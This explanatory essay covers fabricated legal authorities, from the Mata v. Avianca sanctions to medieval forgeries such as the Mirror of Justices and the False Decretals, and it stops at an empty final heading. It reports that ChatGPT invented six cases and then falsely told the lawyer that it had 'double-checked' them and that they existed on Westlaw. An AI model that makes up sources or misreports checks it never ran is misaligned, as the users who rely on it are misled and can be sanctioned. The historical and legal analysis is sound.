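# Fabricated legal authorities: how they spread and get caught, before and after language models

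## Legal citations and the case of Mata v. Avianca

A fabricated legal authority is a nonexistent court decision, quotation or holding (a point of law that a court decided) that someone cites to a court. People forged and misquoted authorities long before computers. Since 2023 the usual source has been language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They compose text from patterns in their training data and sometimes present false content as fact, an error called hallucination. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, counted more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations and reported that fabrications of the older, human-made kind were rare.

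*Mata v. Avianca*, heard in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan, brought the problem to public notice. Daniel Shin of William & Mary Law School called it the first documented instance of potential misconduct by a lawyer using generative AI, as Neumeister reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them* (2023). The case is unusually easy to follow because Judge P. Kevin Castel set out nearly every step in written orders.

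### Why courts follow earlier decisions

The United States is a common law country, so its judges give weight to what earlier judges decided on the same question. Lawyers call this practice *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided. Wayne, Painter and Mayer (2025) write in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a handout for Georgetown University law students, that its purpose is to make outcomes consistent and predictable. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, in a passage reprinted in a Federal Judicial Center text, that precedents "fix the point of departure from which the labor of the judge begins."

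A decision is binding on a court if it comes from a higher court whose territory includes that court. Otherwise it is only persuasive, and a judge may follow it or not depending on how good the reasoning is. The federal system has 94 district courts, which hold trials. Above them are the courts of appeals, twelve of which each cover a region called a circuit, and above those is the Supreme Court. So a federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit, which covers New York, but need not follow the Eleventh, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Wayne and colleagues note that district court decisions bind no other court, though lawyers cite them constantly.

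### How to read a citation

Lawyers present these precedents to a judge in written arguments called briefs. One side files a motion asking for something, the other side files an opposing brief, and the first side can usually file a short reply. The judge's legal assistants, called law clerks, review the filings and check the arguments. A different clerk runs the court's office.

Each citation in a brief shows where to find a precedent. Liu and colleagues explain the format using *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The parties' names are followed by the reporter citation, which means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, a set of books that prints decisions of the courts of appeals. The number 767 is the pinpoint page, where the reader should find the relevant passage. The parentheses contain the court and the year. Castel's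 decision in *Mata* is at 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, in the *Federal Supplement*, the equivalent series for trial courts. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, and lawyers cite those by a number from a commercial database, such as 2019 WL 4639462 for Westlaw.

A reporter citation identifies a decision by its volume and page in a series of printed books. Few of those pages are empty, so a volume and page invented at random within the range of the series will often match the location of a real decision involving different parties.

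After finding a decision, a careful lawyer also checks whether a later court has overruled it. Lawyers do this with a citator, an index of the later decisions that cite a case and how they treated it. The two big American citators are Shepard's, on LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. A 2025 Westlaw printout of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, has a yellow KeyCite flag at the top and a note that a Wyoming federal court "distinguished" it in February 2025, meaning that the Wyoming judge found the two cases different enough to treat differently.

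### The lawsuit and the brief

A metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee on an Avianca flight from San Salvador to New York on August 27, 2019. Mata sued in state court in July 2020. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, which automatically froze lawsuits against the airline, and the two sides agreed to drop the case. Mata sued again on February 2, 2022. Avianca moved the new suit to federal court and asked Judge Castel to dismiss it as filed too late, because the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, gives passengers two years to sue.

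Mata's lawyers responded that New York's three-year limit applied instead, and that the bankruptcy had stopped, or "tolled", the two-year clock. Genuine case law was against them on the second point. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York had rejected the same argument about American Airlines' bankruptcy and dismissed a passenger's claim.

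Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practiced for about thirty years, only in state courts, and was not licensed to appear before Castel, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers. Their firm had limited access to federal cases through the research service Fastcase, and had neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis. According to Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 22, 2023, Schwartz took ChatGPT for "a super search engine." He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it gave a general explanation that cited no cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, Castel wrote, "the chatbot complied by making them up."

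LoDuca filed the resulting *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023) on March 1. Its main authority on the bankruptcy point was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which it quotes at length. In the quotation, the Eleventh Circuit appears to accept Mata's argument and cite *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, supposedly its own decision from 2008. The brief also quotes *Zicherman* at length, and that quotation cites *Miller v. United Airlines*, supposedly a Second Circuit decision from 1999. None of the three exists as cited. A real *Miller* would have bound Castel, at least on the older Warsaw Convention that it supposedly interpreted, while *Varghese* could only have persuaded him.

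In the *Zicherman* passage, the Eleventh Circuit judges supposedly write "we have held" but cite decisions from the Second and Fifth Circuits, a clue that the opinion was fabricated. LoDuca checked the document only for flow and grammar, and read none of the cases, before declaring its contents true under penalty of perjury.

### How the cases came apart

Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. They listed seven by name, in quotation marks. Software developer Simon Willison's timeline of the filings, *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), reproduces part of the reply, which shows that the lawyers had searched for *Varghese* by name, by citation and by its quoted sentences. For *Zicherman*, they found a real 1996 Supreme Court case of that name,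 but it had nothing to do with time limits.

At this point the lawyers could have withdrawn the brief. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT found the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." He also admitted that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and not found it. Castel could not tell whether Schwartz did that search before the March brief or only before the next filing, but thought it damning either way.

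Judge Castel also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. In his April 11 order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), he told LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions and warned that failure to comply would end the lawsuit. He added *Zicherman* in a second order the next day. LoDuca got an extra week by writing that he was on vacation, but he conceded under questioning that Schwartz was the one who was away.

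On April 25, LoDuca submitted eight documents with his *Response in Opposition to Motion* (2023) as a cover. In it he swore that he could not locate *Zicherman* and that six of the other opinions might be incomplete because they were "only what is made available by online database," which he did not name. ChatGPT had invented those six. Willison noticed that the first five exhibits were scans of screenshots that showed a button from ChatGPT's interface.

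The six fake opinions resembled real ones in that they had docket numbers (the serial numbers that courts give to lawsuits) and some named real judges, but their contents had errors and contradictions. *Varghese* begins as Susan Varghese's suit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, becomes Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and stops without a conclusion. *Petersen v. Iran Air* quotes itself as precedent and seems to confuse the District of Columbia with Washington State. *Miller* relies on a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy, but Castel found no public record of one that year, and United filed in 2002.

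Bad writing doesn't prove that an opinion is false, so Avianca and the court also checked the identifying details. On April 26 Avianca's lawyers reported that a Westlaw search had not turned up *Varghese* or *Miller*, and that the docket numbers led to different lawsuits on PACER, the federal courts' online filing system. Castel asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit about *Varghese*. His *Order to Show Cause* (2023) of May 4 records the clerk's answer that no party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010, and that the docket number belonged to a suit by George Cornea. The citation given for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, falls in the middle of a District of Columbia Circuit decision that starts at page 1291. (Castel named that decision inconsistently, as *A.D. v Azar* in May and *J.D. v Azar* in June.) The judge called the situation "an unprecedented circumstance"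 and ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.

On May 25, Schwartz took the blame in his *Affidavit* (2023), identified ChatGPT as the source of the six cases and attached screenshots of a conversation with it. The exchange is easiest to read in Reason's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023). Schwartz asks whether *Varghese* is real, and ChatGPT's answer is yes. When he asks for the source, the reply includes an apology for earlier confusion and the claim that, "[u]pon double-checking," the case "does indeed exist" and is on Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT's last answer is that the other cases are real too.

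ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and, as Willison pointed out, had no way to do so. Its answer to Schwartz's question was a likely continuation of the conversation, since people who are asked whether they are sure tend to say that they have checked.

Schwartz's May affidavit gave the impression that ChatGPT had misled him before he filed by assuring him that the cases were real. In June he swore that he had asked ChatGPT about them only after the order of May 4, when he already suspected they were fake. Castel counted the contradiction against him.

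### The penalty

A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Sanctions for breaking this rule can include striking the document, a reprimand, mandatory training, a fine or referral to disciplinary authorities.

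Castel's second *Order to Show Cause* (2023), dated May 26, extended the proceedings to Schwartz and the firm. At the hearing on June 8, Castel read parts of *Varghese* aloud and asked, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?" Neumeister reported that Schwartz said he had thought they were excerpts from different parts of a longer opinion. The firm's lawyer argued that this was carelessness, not bad faith.

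If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the brief, and after that Castel would only have needed to find their conduct objectively unreasonable. Because Castel was acting on the court's own initiative, Second Circuit precedent required subjective bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough. Castel found bad faith in LoDuca because he had sworn to two documents without making any inquiry and had lied about the vacation. Castel also found that Schwartz had known facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* and *Zicherman* did not exist, and had avoided confirming it. Castel's finding is narrower than the possibility Willison raised in May, that the April documents were a deliberate cover-up.

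The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and send the ruling to Mata and to each judge whom the fake opinions named as author. Castel did not order an apology because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere, but by July 5 they had apologized to Mata and seven judges anyway, according to Law360's page on *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. The sum was small partly because Castel believed their remorse and saw little risk that they would do it again, and partly because Avianca never asked for its legal costs. Castel also meant the penalty to deter other lawyers, a hope that some later judges gave up. He said the record would have looked "quite different" if they had told the truth soon after the March reply.

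Mata also lost the lawsuit. Castel held that nothing, not even a bankruptcy, can toll the two-year limit, according to Lexplug's case brief *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*

The ruling suggests how hard it is to get rid of an invented case. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities, though they caught the mistake themselves. Castel also attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the ruling as an appendix, so its text is now part of a genuine court record.

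### Five kinds of false citation

The term "fake case" is too broad to describe what was wrong with the brief. Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five kinds, based on real court filings. *Mata* has examples of four, because the text of *Varghese* cites many other decisions, some of them real. The Princeton researchers made the example of the fifth kind, the wrong page, by altering a correct citation.

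| Kind | Example | What is wrong | Check needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent case | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | No court issued it | Existence |
| Mismatched name | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | The name belongs to a 1996 Supreme Court case, the address to *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* | Existence, comparing name and address |
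| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 511, where the original had 514 | Right decision, wrong pinpoint page | Support |
| Altered quotation | *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 (1999), quoted on the purpose of the Montreal Convention | The quoted words are not in the decision | Support |
| Misstated holding | *Kaiser Steel v. W.S. Ranch*, 391 U.S. 593 (1968), cited on bankruptcy stays and time limits | The decision does not discuss the bankruptcy stay | Support |

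An existence check looks up whether a decision with the cited name appears at the cited volume and page. It can find the first two kinds if the checker compares the cited name with the name of the decision found there. Someone who looked up 925 F.3d 1339 and saw a decision, but didn't check its name, would have accepted *Varghese* as real.

A real case can be missing from a database. Liu and colleagues found 27,949 distinct citations in federal appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT. About a tenth of them (2,854) were missing from CourtListener, a large free database, and most of those had Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Schwartz's theory that a case might be "unpublished" was therefore not absurd in general, but it was absurd for *Varghese*, which was cited to the *Federal Reporter*, because a decision printed there is published by definition.

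A lookup can't catch the other three kinds, because the decision is real and at the cited location. Catching them takes a support check, which means opening the decision and reading it. The work involved depends on the error. Quotations are the simplest to check, since anyone with the full text can search it for the quoted words. The search will find no match whether the whole sentence was invented or a single word was changed. Checking a page number requires a copy with the printed reporter's page breaks, which free databases often lack.

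Checking a holding requires understanding the case. A reader who skims *Kaiser Steel* for the word "stay" will find it, but that stay was a pause in a federal lawsuit while New Mexico's courts settled a point of state law. Even experts don't always agree on holdings. When a second senior specialist reviewed 40 of the misstated holdings that Liu and colleagues had constructed, the two sides agreed on 95 percent and considered the rest borderline.

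Checking that each case existed would not have been enough for Mata's brief. Castel found that, of the real cases it cited, only *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* fully supported the point for which the brief cited it, while *Doe v. United States* did so in part.

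## Forged and misread authorities before 1900

Using a database, Avianca's lawyers found in two weeks that *Varghese* did not exist. Some older false authorities lasted for centuries. Checking one could mean finding a manuscript in a college library and reading it in Latin or in law French, which English lawyers kept writing long after they had stopped speaking it. Three well-documented examples are a thirteenth-century law book full of invented history, a line from a fifteenth-century lawsuit that a later writer may have mistranslated, and a set of letters that ninth-century clergy forged in the names of early popes.

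### The Mirror of Justices

An unknown author wrote the *Mirror of Justices*, a short guide to English law, probably between 1285 and 1290. The last of its five chapters lists "abuses" that the author wanted corrected. Much of the book is real law, taken mainly from Bracton, the great English law treatise of the thirteenth century. The author made up a good deal of the rest, including an original constitution for England under Alfred the Great, the ninth-century king of Wessex, and a long list naming the judges Alfred supposedly punished and the people they had wrongly condemned.

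In the most famous passage, King Alfred "had forty-four judges hanged as homicides for their false judgments" in a single year. *Regulation of Judicial Misconduct from Late Antiquity to the Early Middle Ages* (2011) reprints it with a warning that it is not evidence about Alfred's reign. To a lawyer who believed them, these stories were almost precedents, because they had a named judge, a ruling, and a king who had declared the ruling wrong.

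Only one manuscript from the period survives. It belonged to Andrew Horn, an early fourteenth-century London fishmonger and lawyer, and it opens with Latin verses that name him. Readers took Horn for the author, and the first English edition (1646) has his name on the title page. The historian Jeremy Catto has since argued that the verses only show who owned the book.

Tudor lawyers passed copies around and cited the *Mirror* as a work from before the Norman Conquest of 1066. Its reputation owed most to Sir Edward Coke (1552–1634), a chief justice under James I and the most influential English legal writer of the age. James Kent, an American judge, notes in his lecture *Of the Principal Publications on the Common Law* that Coke spoke highly of the book's authority and thought most of it older than the Conquest. Coke then used it in his *Institutes*, the textbooks from which generations of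 lawyers learned. According to *The Mirrour of Justices*, a library note by William & Mary Law School, other authors trusted Coke and so kept up the book's reputation.

*Why Good Lawyers are such Bad Historians* (Garnett, 2015), a lecture on Coke, explains how he came to believe that the common law existed before the Norman Conquest. Coke distrusted chronicles because he thought monks could not understand legal documents, and he preferred to work backwards from legal records. One of these recorded a claim made in 1352 by the abbot of Bury St Edmunds that his predecessors had heard a certain kind of land dispute since before the Conquest. Coke noted that such a dispute began with a writ (a formal written order) that went to a sheriff and called for a jury of twelve, and that the court of chancery issued all writs. He concluded that sheriffs, juries and chancery must have existed before 1066,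 and that the common law must have existed too, since the writs contained its principles.

The argument works only if the abbot was right about events about three hundred years before his time. Coke had no independent evidence for the abbot's account, but he accepted it because he had no evidence against it. A reader who already expected thirteenth-century institutions in Saxon England would not have been suspicious when the *Mirror* put them there.

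Coke also had a political reason. James had suggested that William the Conqueror imposed new laws on a conquered people, which implied that the law came from the king. Coke wanted the law to be older than any king, so that it would bind James as well.

### How one invented claim spread

The *Mirror* credits Alfred with appointing coroners in every county. *The Origins of the Office of Coroner* (1958) traces this claim to Coke's *Institutes* and later legal writers, who accepted it without question. A rhyming charter seemed to confirm it. In the charter, King Athelstan, Alfred's grandson, supposedly gave Beverley Minster the right to hold its own inquests and kept out any "other coroner". The charter is a forgery too, probably from the reign of Edward II in the early fourteenth century.

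Two false documents that appeared to have separate origins supported each other. In the 1850s people could still seriously discuss whether Roman Britain had had coroners, although the creation of the office is usually dated to 1194.

Scholars had doubts well before then. George Hickes questioned the *Mirror*'s Saxon origin in 1703, but *Georgicum*, a pamphlet of 1716, still presented it as "an ancient Law Book, Writ before the Conquest" that Horn had later enlarged. In 1832 the historian Francis Palgrave rejected it as evidence of Saxon law and called it "a very curious specimen of the apocrypha of the law." According to Kent, Chief Justice Tindal still described it as a book of great authority a few years later.

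The belief that someone had enlarged an older book did a lot to protect the *Mirror* from being discredited. The text mentions the Statute of Westminster II, so its author cannot have finished it before 1285, but a believer could attribute every such anachronism to Horn and still accept the rest. As late as the 1860s, W. F. Finlason, who edited a standard history of English law, wrote that the text was from the reign of Edward I but incorporated a work from Alfred's time. No single error could refute that, so someone had to go through the whole book and show that the supposedly ancient layer was invented too.

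In 1895 F. W. Maitland, the leading historian of English law, compared the *Mirror* with genuine sources in his introduction to William Joseph Whittaker's edition for the Selden Society, which publishes old legal texts. He found real law mixed with fabrication and called the author "fantastic and irresponsible". He also blamed Coke. Anglocat on the Prowl's *go to mirror boy* (2011), a blog post, quotes his remark that "the credulous Coke" had "filled his Institutes with tales from the Mirror". The book was by then about six hundred years old, and Coke had taken it up nearly three hundred years earlier.

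Maitland concluded that the author was a kind of practical joker. In a 1999 essay, the legal historian David Seipp took the less common view that the book was the work of a serious legal mind. Seipp reads the title literally, as a mirror in which judges could see their own faults and what the law ought to be. The author calls himself a "prosecutor of false judges" who had been "falsely imprisoned", and he had real misconduct to complain about, since inquiries in 1289 led to the arrest of several leading judges. If Seipp is right, the book was closer to a reform pamphlet than to a hoax, though that would not be evidence that the forty-four hangings took place.

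Garnett defends Coke against Maitland, arguing that Coke was artful and selective rather than credulous. When Coke repeated the legend that a Trojan refugee named Brutus had compiled Britain's first laws in Greek, he added that the grounds for it were best known to the authors, which Garnett takes as a joke. This defence is persuasive about Brutus but less so about the *Mirror*, since Garnett himself thinks Coke was determined to accept its claimed age. A student learning law from the *Institutes* had little chance of telling which authorities Coke had cited seriously.

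### After Maitland

The *Mirror* continued to affect English law after Maitland's introduction. In *Bebb v. Law Society* (1914), a woman sued for the right to become a solicitor. Coke had written, citing the *Mirror*, that women could not be attorneys. The Law Gazette recounts that Lord Cozens-Hardy, the senior judge on the appeal, conceded that the *Mirror* was not among the best authorities but accepted Coke's view of the law anyway. A post on a University of Bristol blog, *sir edward coke*, quotes Lord Justice Swinfen Eady, who acknowledged that the *Mirror* had been impugned but answered that "the authority of Lord Coke is not".

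So the judges knew that the source was doubtful, but still relied on Coke, who had relied on it. Frederick Pollock, the editor of the law reports, objected in the footnotes, pointing out that Coke's reference was wrong and that Coke had a habit of backing up what he knew from practice with "an apocryphal authority".

Pollock's remark cuts both ways, though. If Coke was reporting the real practice of his time, then the false citation was decoration, and removing it would have left his statement standing. Swinfen Eady made a similar point when he said that the unbroken practice of centuries was enough to decide the case. Bebb would probably have lost without the *Mirror*. (In 1738 someone had cited the same book to show that women could be justices of the peace.)

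### Prisot's "ancien scripture"

The second example is a dispute over what two words in the original case mean. Everyone agrees that the case is real, and no document was forged.

As a law student in the 1760s, Thomas Jefferson tried to find out where English judges had got the rule that Christianity is part of the common law, which they used to punish blasphemy. He traced the citations back to a lawsuit of 1455–56 against the Bishop of Lincoln. He sent his notes to a friend in 1814, in the letter *To Dr. Thomas Cooper*.

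A parish priest had died, and two people each claimed the right to choose the next one. The bishop said that under church law he did not have to accept either candidate until a church court had looked into the rival claims. He also said that one of the claimants had to ask for that inquiry. Neither claimant did. After six months the choice passed to the bishop, who filled the post himself. One claimant sued, and the common law judges had to consider how far to respect the church's rules.

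During the argument Prisot, the chief justice, said in law French that the court should give credence to those laws that the people of holy church have "en ancien scripture". Jefferson read this as "in ancient writing", meaning the church's old written laws. Henry Finch's 1613 law book cited Prisot as authority for the rule that the law gives credence to church laws that "have warrant in Holy Scripture". If Jefferson was right, Finch had turned a remark about the church's written laws into one about the Bible.

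Jefferson then listed the later writers and what each had cited.

| Writer or court | Statement | Authority cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisot, 1455–56 | Courts should credit church laws found "en ancien scripture" | None; his own argument |
| Finch, 1613 | The law credits church laws that have warrant in "Holy Scripture" | Prisot |
| Wingate, 1658 | Finch's words, now as a maxim of the common law | Prisot |
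| Sheppard, 1675 | The same words | Prisot's case, Finch and Wingate |
| Hale, in *King v. Taylor* | "Christianity is parcel of the laws of England" | None |
| The court in *King v. Woolston*, 1728 | Refused to hear argument on whether the common law punished writing against Christianity | *Taylor* |
| Wood, in his *Institute* | All blasphemy and profaneness are common law offences | *Woolston* |
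| Blackstone, about 1763 | Christianity is part of the laws of England | *Taylor* and *Woolston* |
| Mansfield, 1767 | The "essential principles of revealed religion" are part of the common law | None |

Wingate copied Finch's wording but cited only Prisot, so a reader would have thought that Wingate had checked the original and come to the same view. By the time Sheppard wrote, one sentence of Finch's looked like three authorities. The court in *Woolston* then refused to consider the question, on the ground that *Taylor* had settled it.

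Jefferson concluded that the authorities were "all hanging on the same hook", namely Prisot's distorted words, "or on one another, or nobody." The last possibility matters more than he acknowledged, because Sir Matthew Hale cited no one in *Taylor*, and every later authority in the table traces back to Hale, except Mansfield, who traces back to no one. Hale may have had Finch or Sheppard in mind, but Jefferson offers no evidence that he did. Jefferson documents one chain from Prisot to Sheppard and another from Hale to Blackstone, but no link between them, so even if Finch's translation was wrong, it may not have caused the doctrine.

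Jefferson gave four reasons for his reading of Prisot:

- "Ancient scripture", if it meant the Bible, would have to mean the Old Testament as opposed to the New. Nobody who cited Prisot wanted to leave out the New Testament.
- Prisot goes on to say that the common law is the foundation of all kinds of laws. In England that was true of church law, which had force only as far as the common law admitted it. No Christian would say that the Bible gets its authority from the common law.
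- The whole case was about how far to respect church law. In one summary of it, another judge, Littleton, says that common law judges take notice of the law of the church and of the admiralty, the court for maritime cases.
- The rule in dispute, about who appoints a priest, was man-made, and a legislator could change it.

The second and third reasons are the strongest because they come from the case itself. Jefferson added that no judgment seems to have been given, so even on Finch's reading the line was a remark made during argument, not a holding.

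### Story's reply

Joseph Story, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, disagreed with Jefferson. He had seen a letter by Jefferson in a newspaper and looked up the original authorities. In September 1824 he wrote to the scholar Edward Everett that he found Jefferson's reasoning plausible but his "construction of the word untenable." Story did not say in the letter how he would have translated the word. A reader's comment under American Creation's *What's Horsa to him, or he to Horsa?* (2014) reproduces his answer.

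Story's second argument did not depend on translation. Prisot, he wrote, "did not make, or declare the law" but "spoke to a fact." England had an established church and church courts as old as any part of the common law that anyone could trace, and it had put heretics to death. Story could not see how insulting the established religion could have been lawful there, whatever Prisot had meant.

Jefferson had already answered this in notes he wrote long before Story's letter. He defined the common law as the customs the Saxons brought to England in the fifth century, as changed by lawmakers up to Magna Carta in 1215. The Saxons were pagans when they arrived, and their kings converted only between about 598 and 686. Jefferson found no later law that adopted Christianity, and he noted that Bracton, himself a churchman, mentions none. Anyone who relied on a lost law, he argued, had to prove that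 it had existed and what it contained.

Story and Jefferson disagreed partly because they meant different things by "common law." Story meant the legal order of a Christian kingdom, in which the courts recognized Christianity as true and established, while Jefferson meant a body of custom with a starting date and required proof of every addition. Jefferson's reading of Prisot is stronger, since it fits the dispute Prisot was addressing and Story's letter offers no alternative. But Story's evidence that English law protected Christianity is hard to dismiss. The episode is best described as a disputed misreading, and nothing suggests that Finch meant to deceive anyone.

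Jefferson was less reliable at identifying forgeries. Alfred's law code opens with several chapters of the Book of Exodus, which Jefferson called "a manifest forgery" by some monk. His reasons were that Exodus punishes murder with death while Alfred's own laws impose a fine, and that Alfred says he collected his laws from earlier kings and doesn't mention the Bible. But historians now generally accept the biblical chapters as part of Alfred's original code. Contradictions also helped expose the fake *Varghese* opinion, but in that case the court confirmed its suspicion by asking the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, while Jefferson had nobody to ask.

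### The False Decretals

Forgers have deceived churches as well as courts. A decretal is a letter in which a pope rules on a point of church law. Around the middle of the ninth century, clergy in what is now northern France produced a large collection of decretals under the name of Isidorus Mercator. They mixed genuine letters and records of church councils with dozens of forgeries, including a series supposedly by the popes of the first three centuries. Many of the forged letters protect bishops by making it hard to put them on trial and by allowing them to bypass their archbishops and appeal to Rome.

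The forgers assembled the letters mostly from sentences in real texts written after the letters' supposed dates, which made them sound right to anyone who knew church literature. Other compilers copied extracts into their own collections. Many passages passed from these collections into Gratian's *Decretum*, the textbook of about 1140 that medieval church lawyers studied. A student reading Gratian saw an early pope's name above a short passage, with no sign of where Gratian had found it.

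Scholars raised doubts about the letters in the fifteenth century, and Protestant historians attacked them in the sixteenth. Francisco Torres, a Jesuit, published a defence of them. In 1628, nearly eight hundred years after the forgery, the French Protestant David Blondel settled the matter by tracing the passages to their sources. Letters attributed to popes who had died by the early fourth century quoted a Latin Bible that Jerome translated only at the end of that century.

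### Why exposure took so long

An existence check would have passed all three. The *Mirror* was a real book, Prisot's case is where Finch said it was, and anyone could open a manuscript of the decretals and find the letters. Exposing them took something closer to a support check, in which a reader went back to the oldest text and asked whether it could be what later writers said it was. Maitland, Jefferson and Blondel all did this. The writers before them had mostly read one another, and every new citation made the claim look better supported without adding any evidence. (In a modern lawsuit the same kind of copying can take weeks.)

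Poor access to the texts explains part of the delay. The *Mirror* was not printed until 1642, and Jefferson had to work from medieval reports in abbreviated law French. But poor access can't be the whole explanation, because Hickes doubted the *Mirror* 192 years before Maitland's introduction, and judges continued to cite it after both.

Garnett, borrowing an observation of Maitland's, suggests another reason. Historians want the original text, while lawyers want an authoritative one, and once courts have relied on a doctrine, lawyers see little point in investigating its origins. The lawyers have a point, because people arrange their affairs around settled rules, and a rule that courts have applied for two centuries arguably has an authority of its own, however it began. Jefferson would not accept this, and wrote that "We take no judge's word for what the law is" beyond what the judge's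 own authorities support. Cozens-Hardy, by contrast, said in *Bebb* that Coke's opinion on the common law "requires no sanction from anybody else".

Detection also depended on who had a reason to look. Blondel was a Protestant attacking documents that supported papal power. Jefferson openly despised what he called the alliance between church and state. Even Coke had a careful critic in his own lifetime, the Jesuit Robert Parsons, who took apart his historical authorities for the claim that English kings had always governed the church. Coke answered with more documents, including a law code of William I that he believed was genuine but was also a fake. Maitland, who came last, is the exception, a historian with no obvious stake in the result.

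## Invented citations from 1900 to 2022

Liu and colleagues call human-made fabrications rare and support this with a footnote giving one example, *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, a civil case in the federal trial court in Puerto Rico. The footnote cites a document of December 2, 2009, and describes it as "discussing such a made-up citation," but does not include who made the citation up, who noticed, or whether the court punished anyone. Web searches do not turn up the document, so those facts remain unknown.

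Alsbrook is no more specific in *Strong Democracies Need Reliable Citations*. She notes that lawyers could cite nonexistent cases before generative AI too, especially since so many real ones are behind paywalls, but her footnote gives no example. Searching the open web for other American rulings issued before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, that deal with nonexistent cases returns almost only AI cases from later years. Many trial court rulings are available only through Westlaw, Lexis or PACER, and a search there could well find more, so the one example found is a minimum and doesn't indicate the real number.

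Searches for old cases can now also turn up ones invented by language models. *The Pillow Case*, a newsletter article from Law Learning Machines, describes *In the Matter of Burghardt*, a supposed New York disciplinary case of 1986, and later reveals that ChatGPT made it up. In the invented case, Michael Burghardt filed a brief with correctly formatted but fake citations, some with fake quotations, and claimed under questioning that the cases were unpublished. If real, it would be a clear forerunner of *Mata*. One clue that it is fake is the penalty. Burghardt was supposedly "disbarred for two years", but a lawyer who loses the right to practice for a fixed term is normally suspended, not disbarred.

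### Misquoting real authorities

A lawyer who wanted a stronger precedent than the published cases offered could quote a real case selectively, which was safer than inventing one. A judge who looked up the case would find it, and the lawyer could defend the omissions as a difference of interpretation.

Courts sometimes punished parties and lawyers for misquoting legal authorities. Litigation and Trial, a lawyer's blog, collected examples in a 2012 post and updated it in 2019. In *Malhiot v. Southern California Retail Clerks Union* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, on its own initiative, penalized a party for deliberately misquoting a statute. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a sanction against a government lawyer who had omitted significant parts of the opinions she quoted and added emphasis to one without saying so.

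Judges disagreed about whether to punish a lawyer for failing to mention an unfavorable precedent. The Ninth Circuit overturned one such penalty in 1986, reasoning that no rule requires a lawyer to do the opponent's research. But the Federal Circuit wrote in 2003 that it knew of no appellate decision holding that Rule 11 does not cover distorting a precedent.

False quotations also circulated among people without lawyers. So-called sovereign citizens, who believe that governments have no power over them unless they consent, share lists of Supreme Court quotations to use in court. One favorite is attributed to *Penhallow v. Doane's Administrators*, a real 1795 decision about a captured ship. According to the quotation, a government "can interface only with other artificial persons" and so has no authority over living ones. The citation would pass an existence check but fail a support check,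 because the sentence is not in the decision. It could hardly be, since "interface" did not become a verb until the twentieth century, the same kind of anachronism that David Blondel had used to expose the forged papal letters.

### Orders that no judge signed

Some lawyers forged whole documents, but in the best-documented cases they used the forgeries to fool their own clients. *Inquiry Commission v. Smith*, a February 2005 Kentucky Supreme Court order available on FindLaw, describes an elaborate example.

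Barry Sloan Smith sued Pepsi-Cola on behalf of Ruth Thrasher, who said that a staple had lodged in her throat while she was drinking a can of Mountain Dew. Federal judge Thomas Russell dismissed the suit in March 2003 because Smith had not handed over required information. For about ten months, Smith hid the dismissal from Thrasher and led her to believe that Pepsi was willing to settle for two million dollars. He gave her two court orders on which he had forged Russell's signature, one of them setting a trial date, and once pretended to phone the judge in front of her.

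Thrasher found out because Smith told her that Pepsi was changing lawyers. She followed this up, and Pepsi's lawyer told her the case was over. Another client, Ronnie Byers, asked a second lawyer to look into his lawsuit, and it turned out that Smith had never filed it. One of Byers's orders came from a "Chief Regional Judge for the Eastern District of Kentucky", a title that does not exist in the federal courts. Russell fined Smith $5,000 for contempt after he failed to appear in court to explain himself, and the Kentucky Supreme Court temporarily suspended him.

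A New York court suspended an experienced lawyer for two years from August 1999 because she had fabricated motion papers to calm a dissatisfied client (FindLaw).

None of these documents was a fabricated authority, because nobody cited them to a court. Smith put a judge's name on the papers but did not intend a judge to see them. A forger who could choose would deceive a client rather than an opposing lawyer, because clients seldom look up a docket, while opposing lawyers know how to and have good reason to.

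### Forged orders sent to Google

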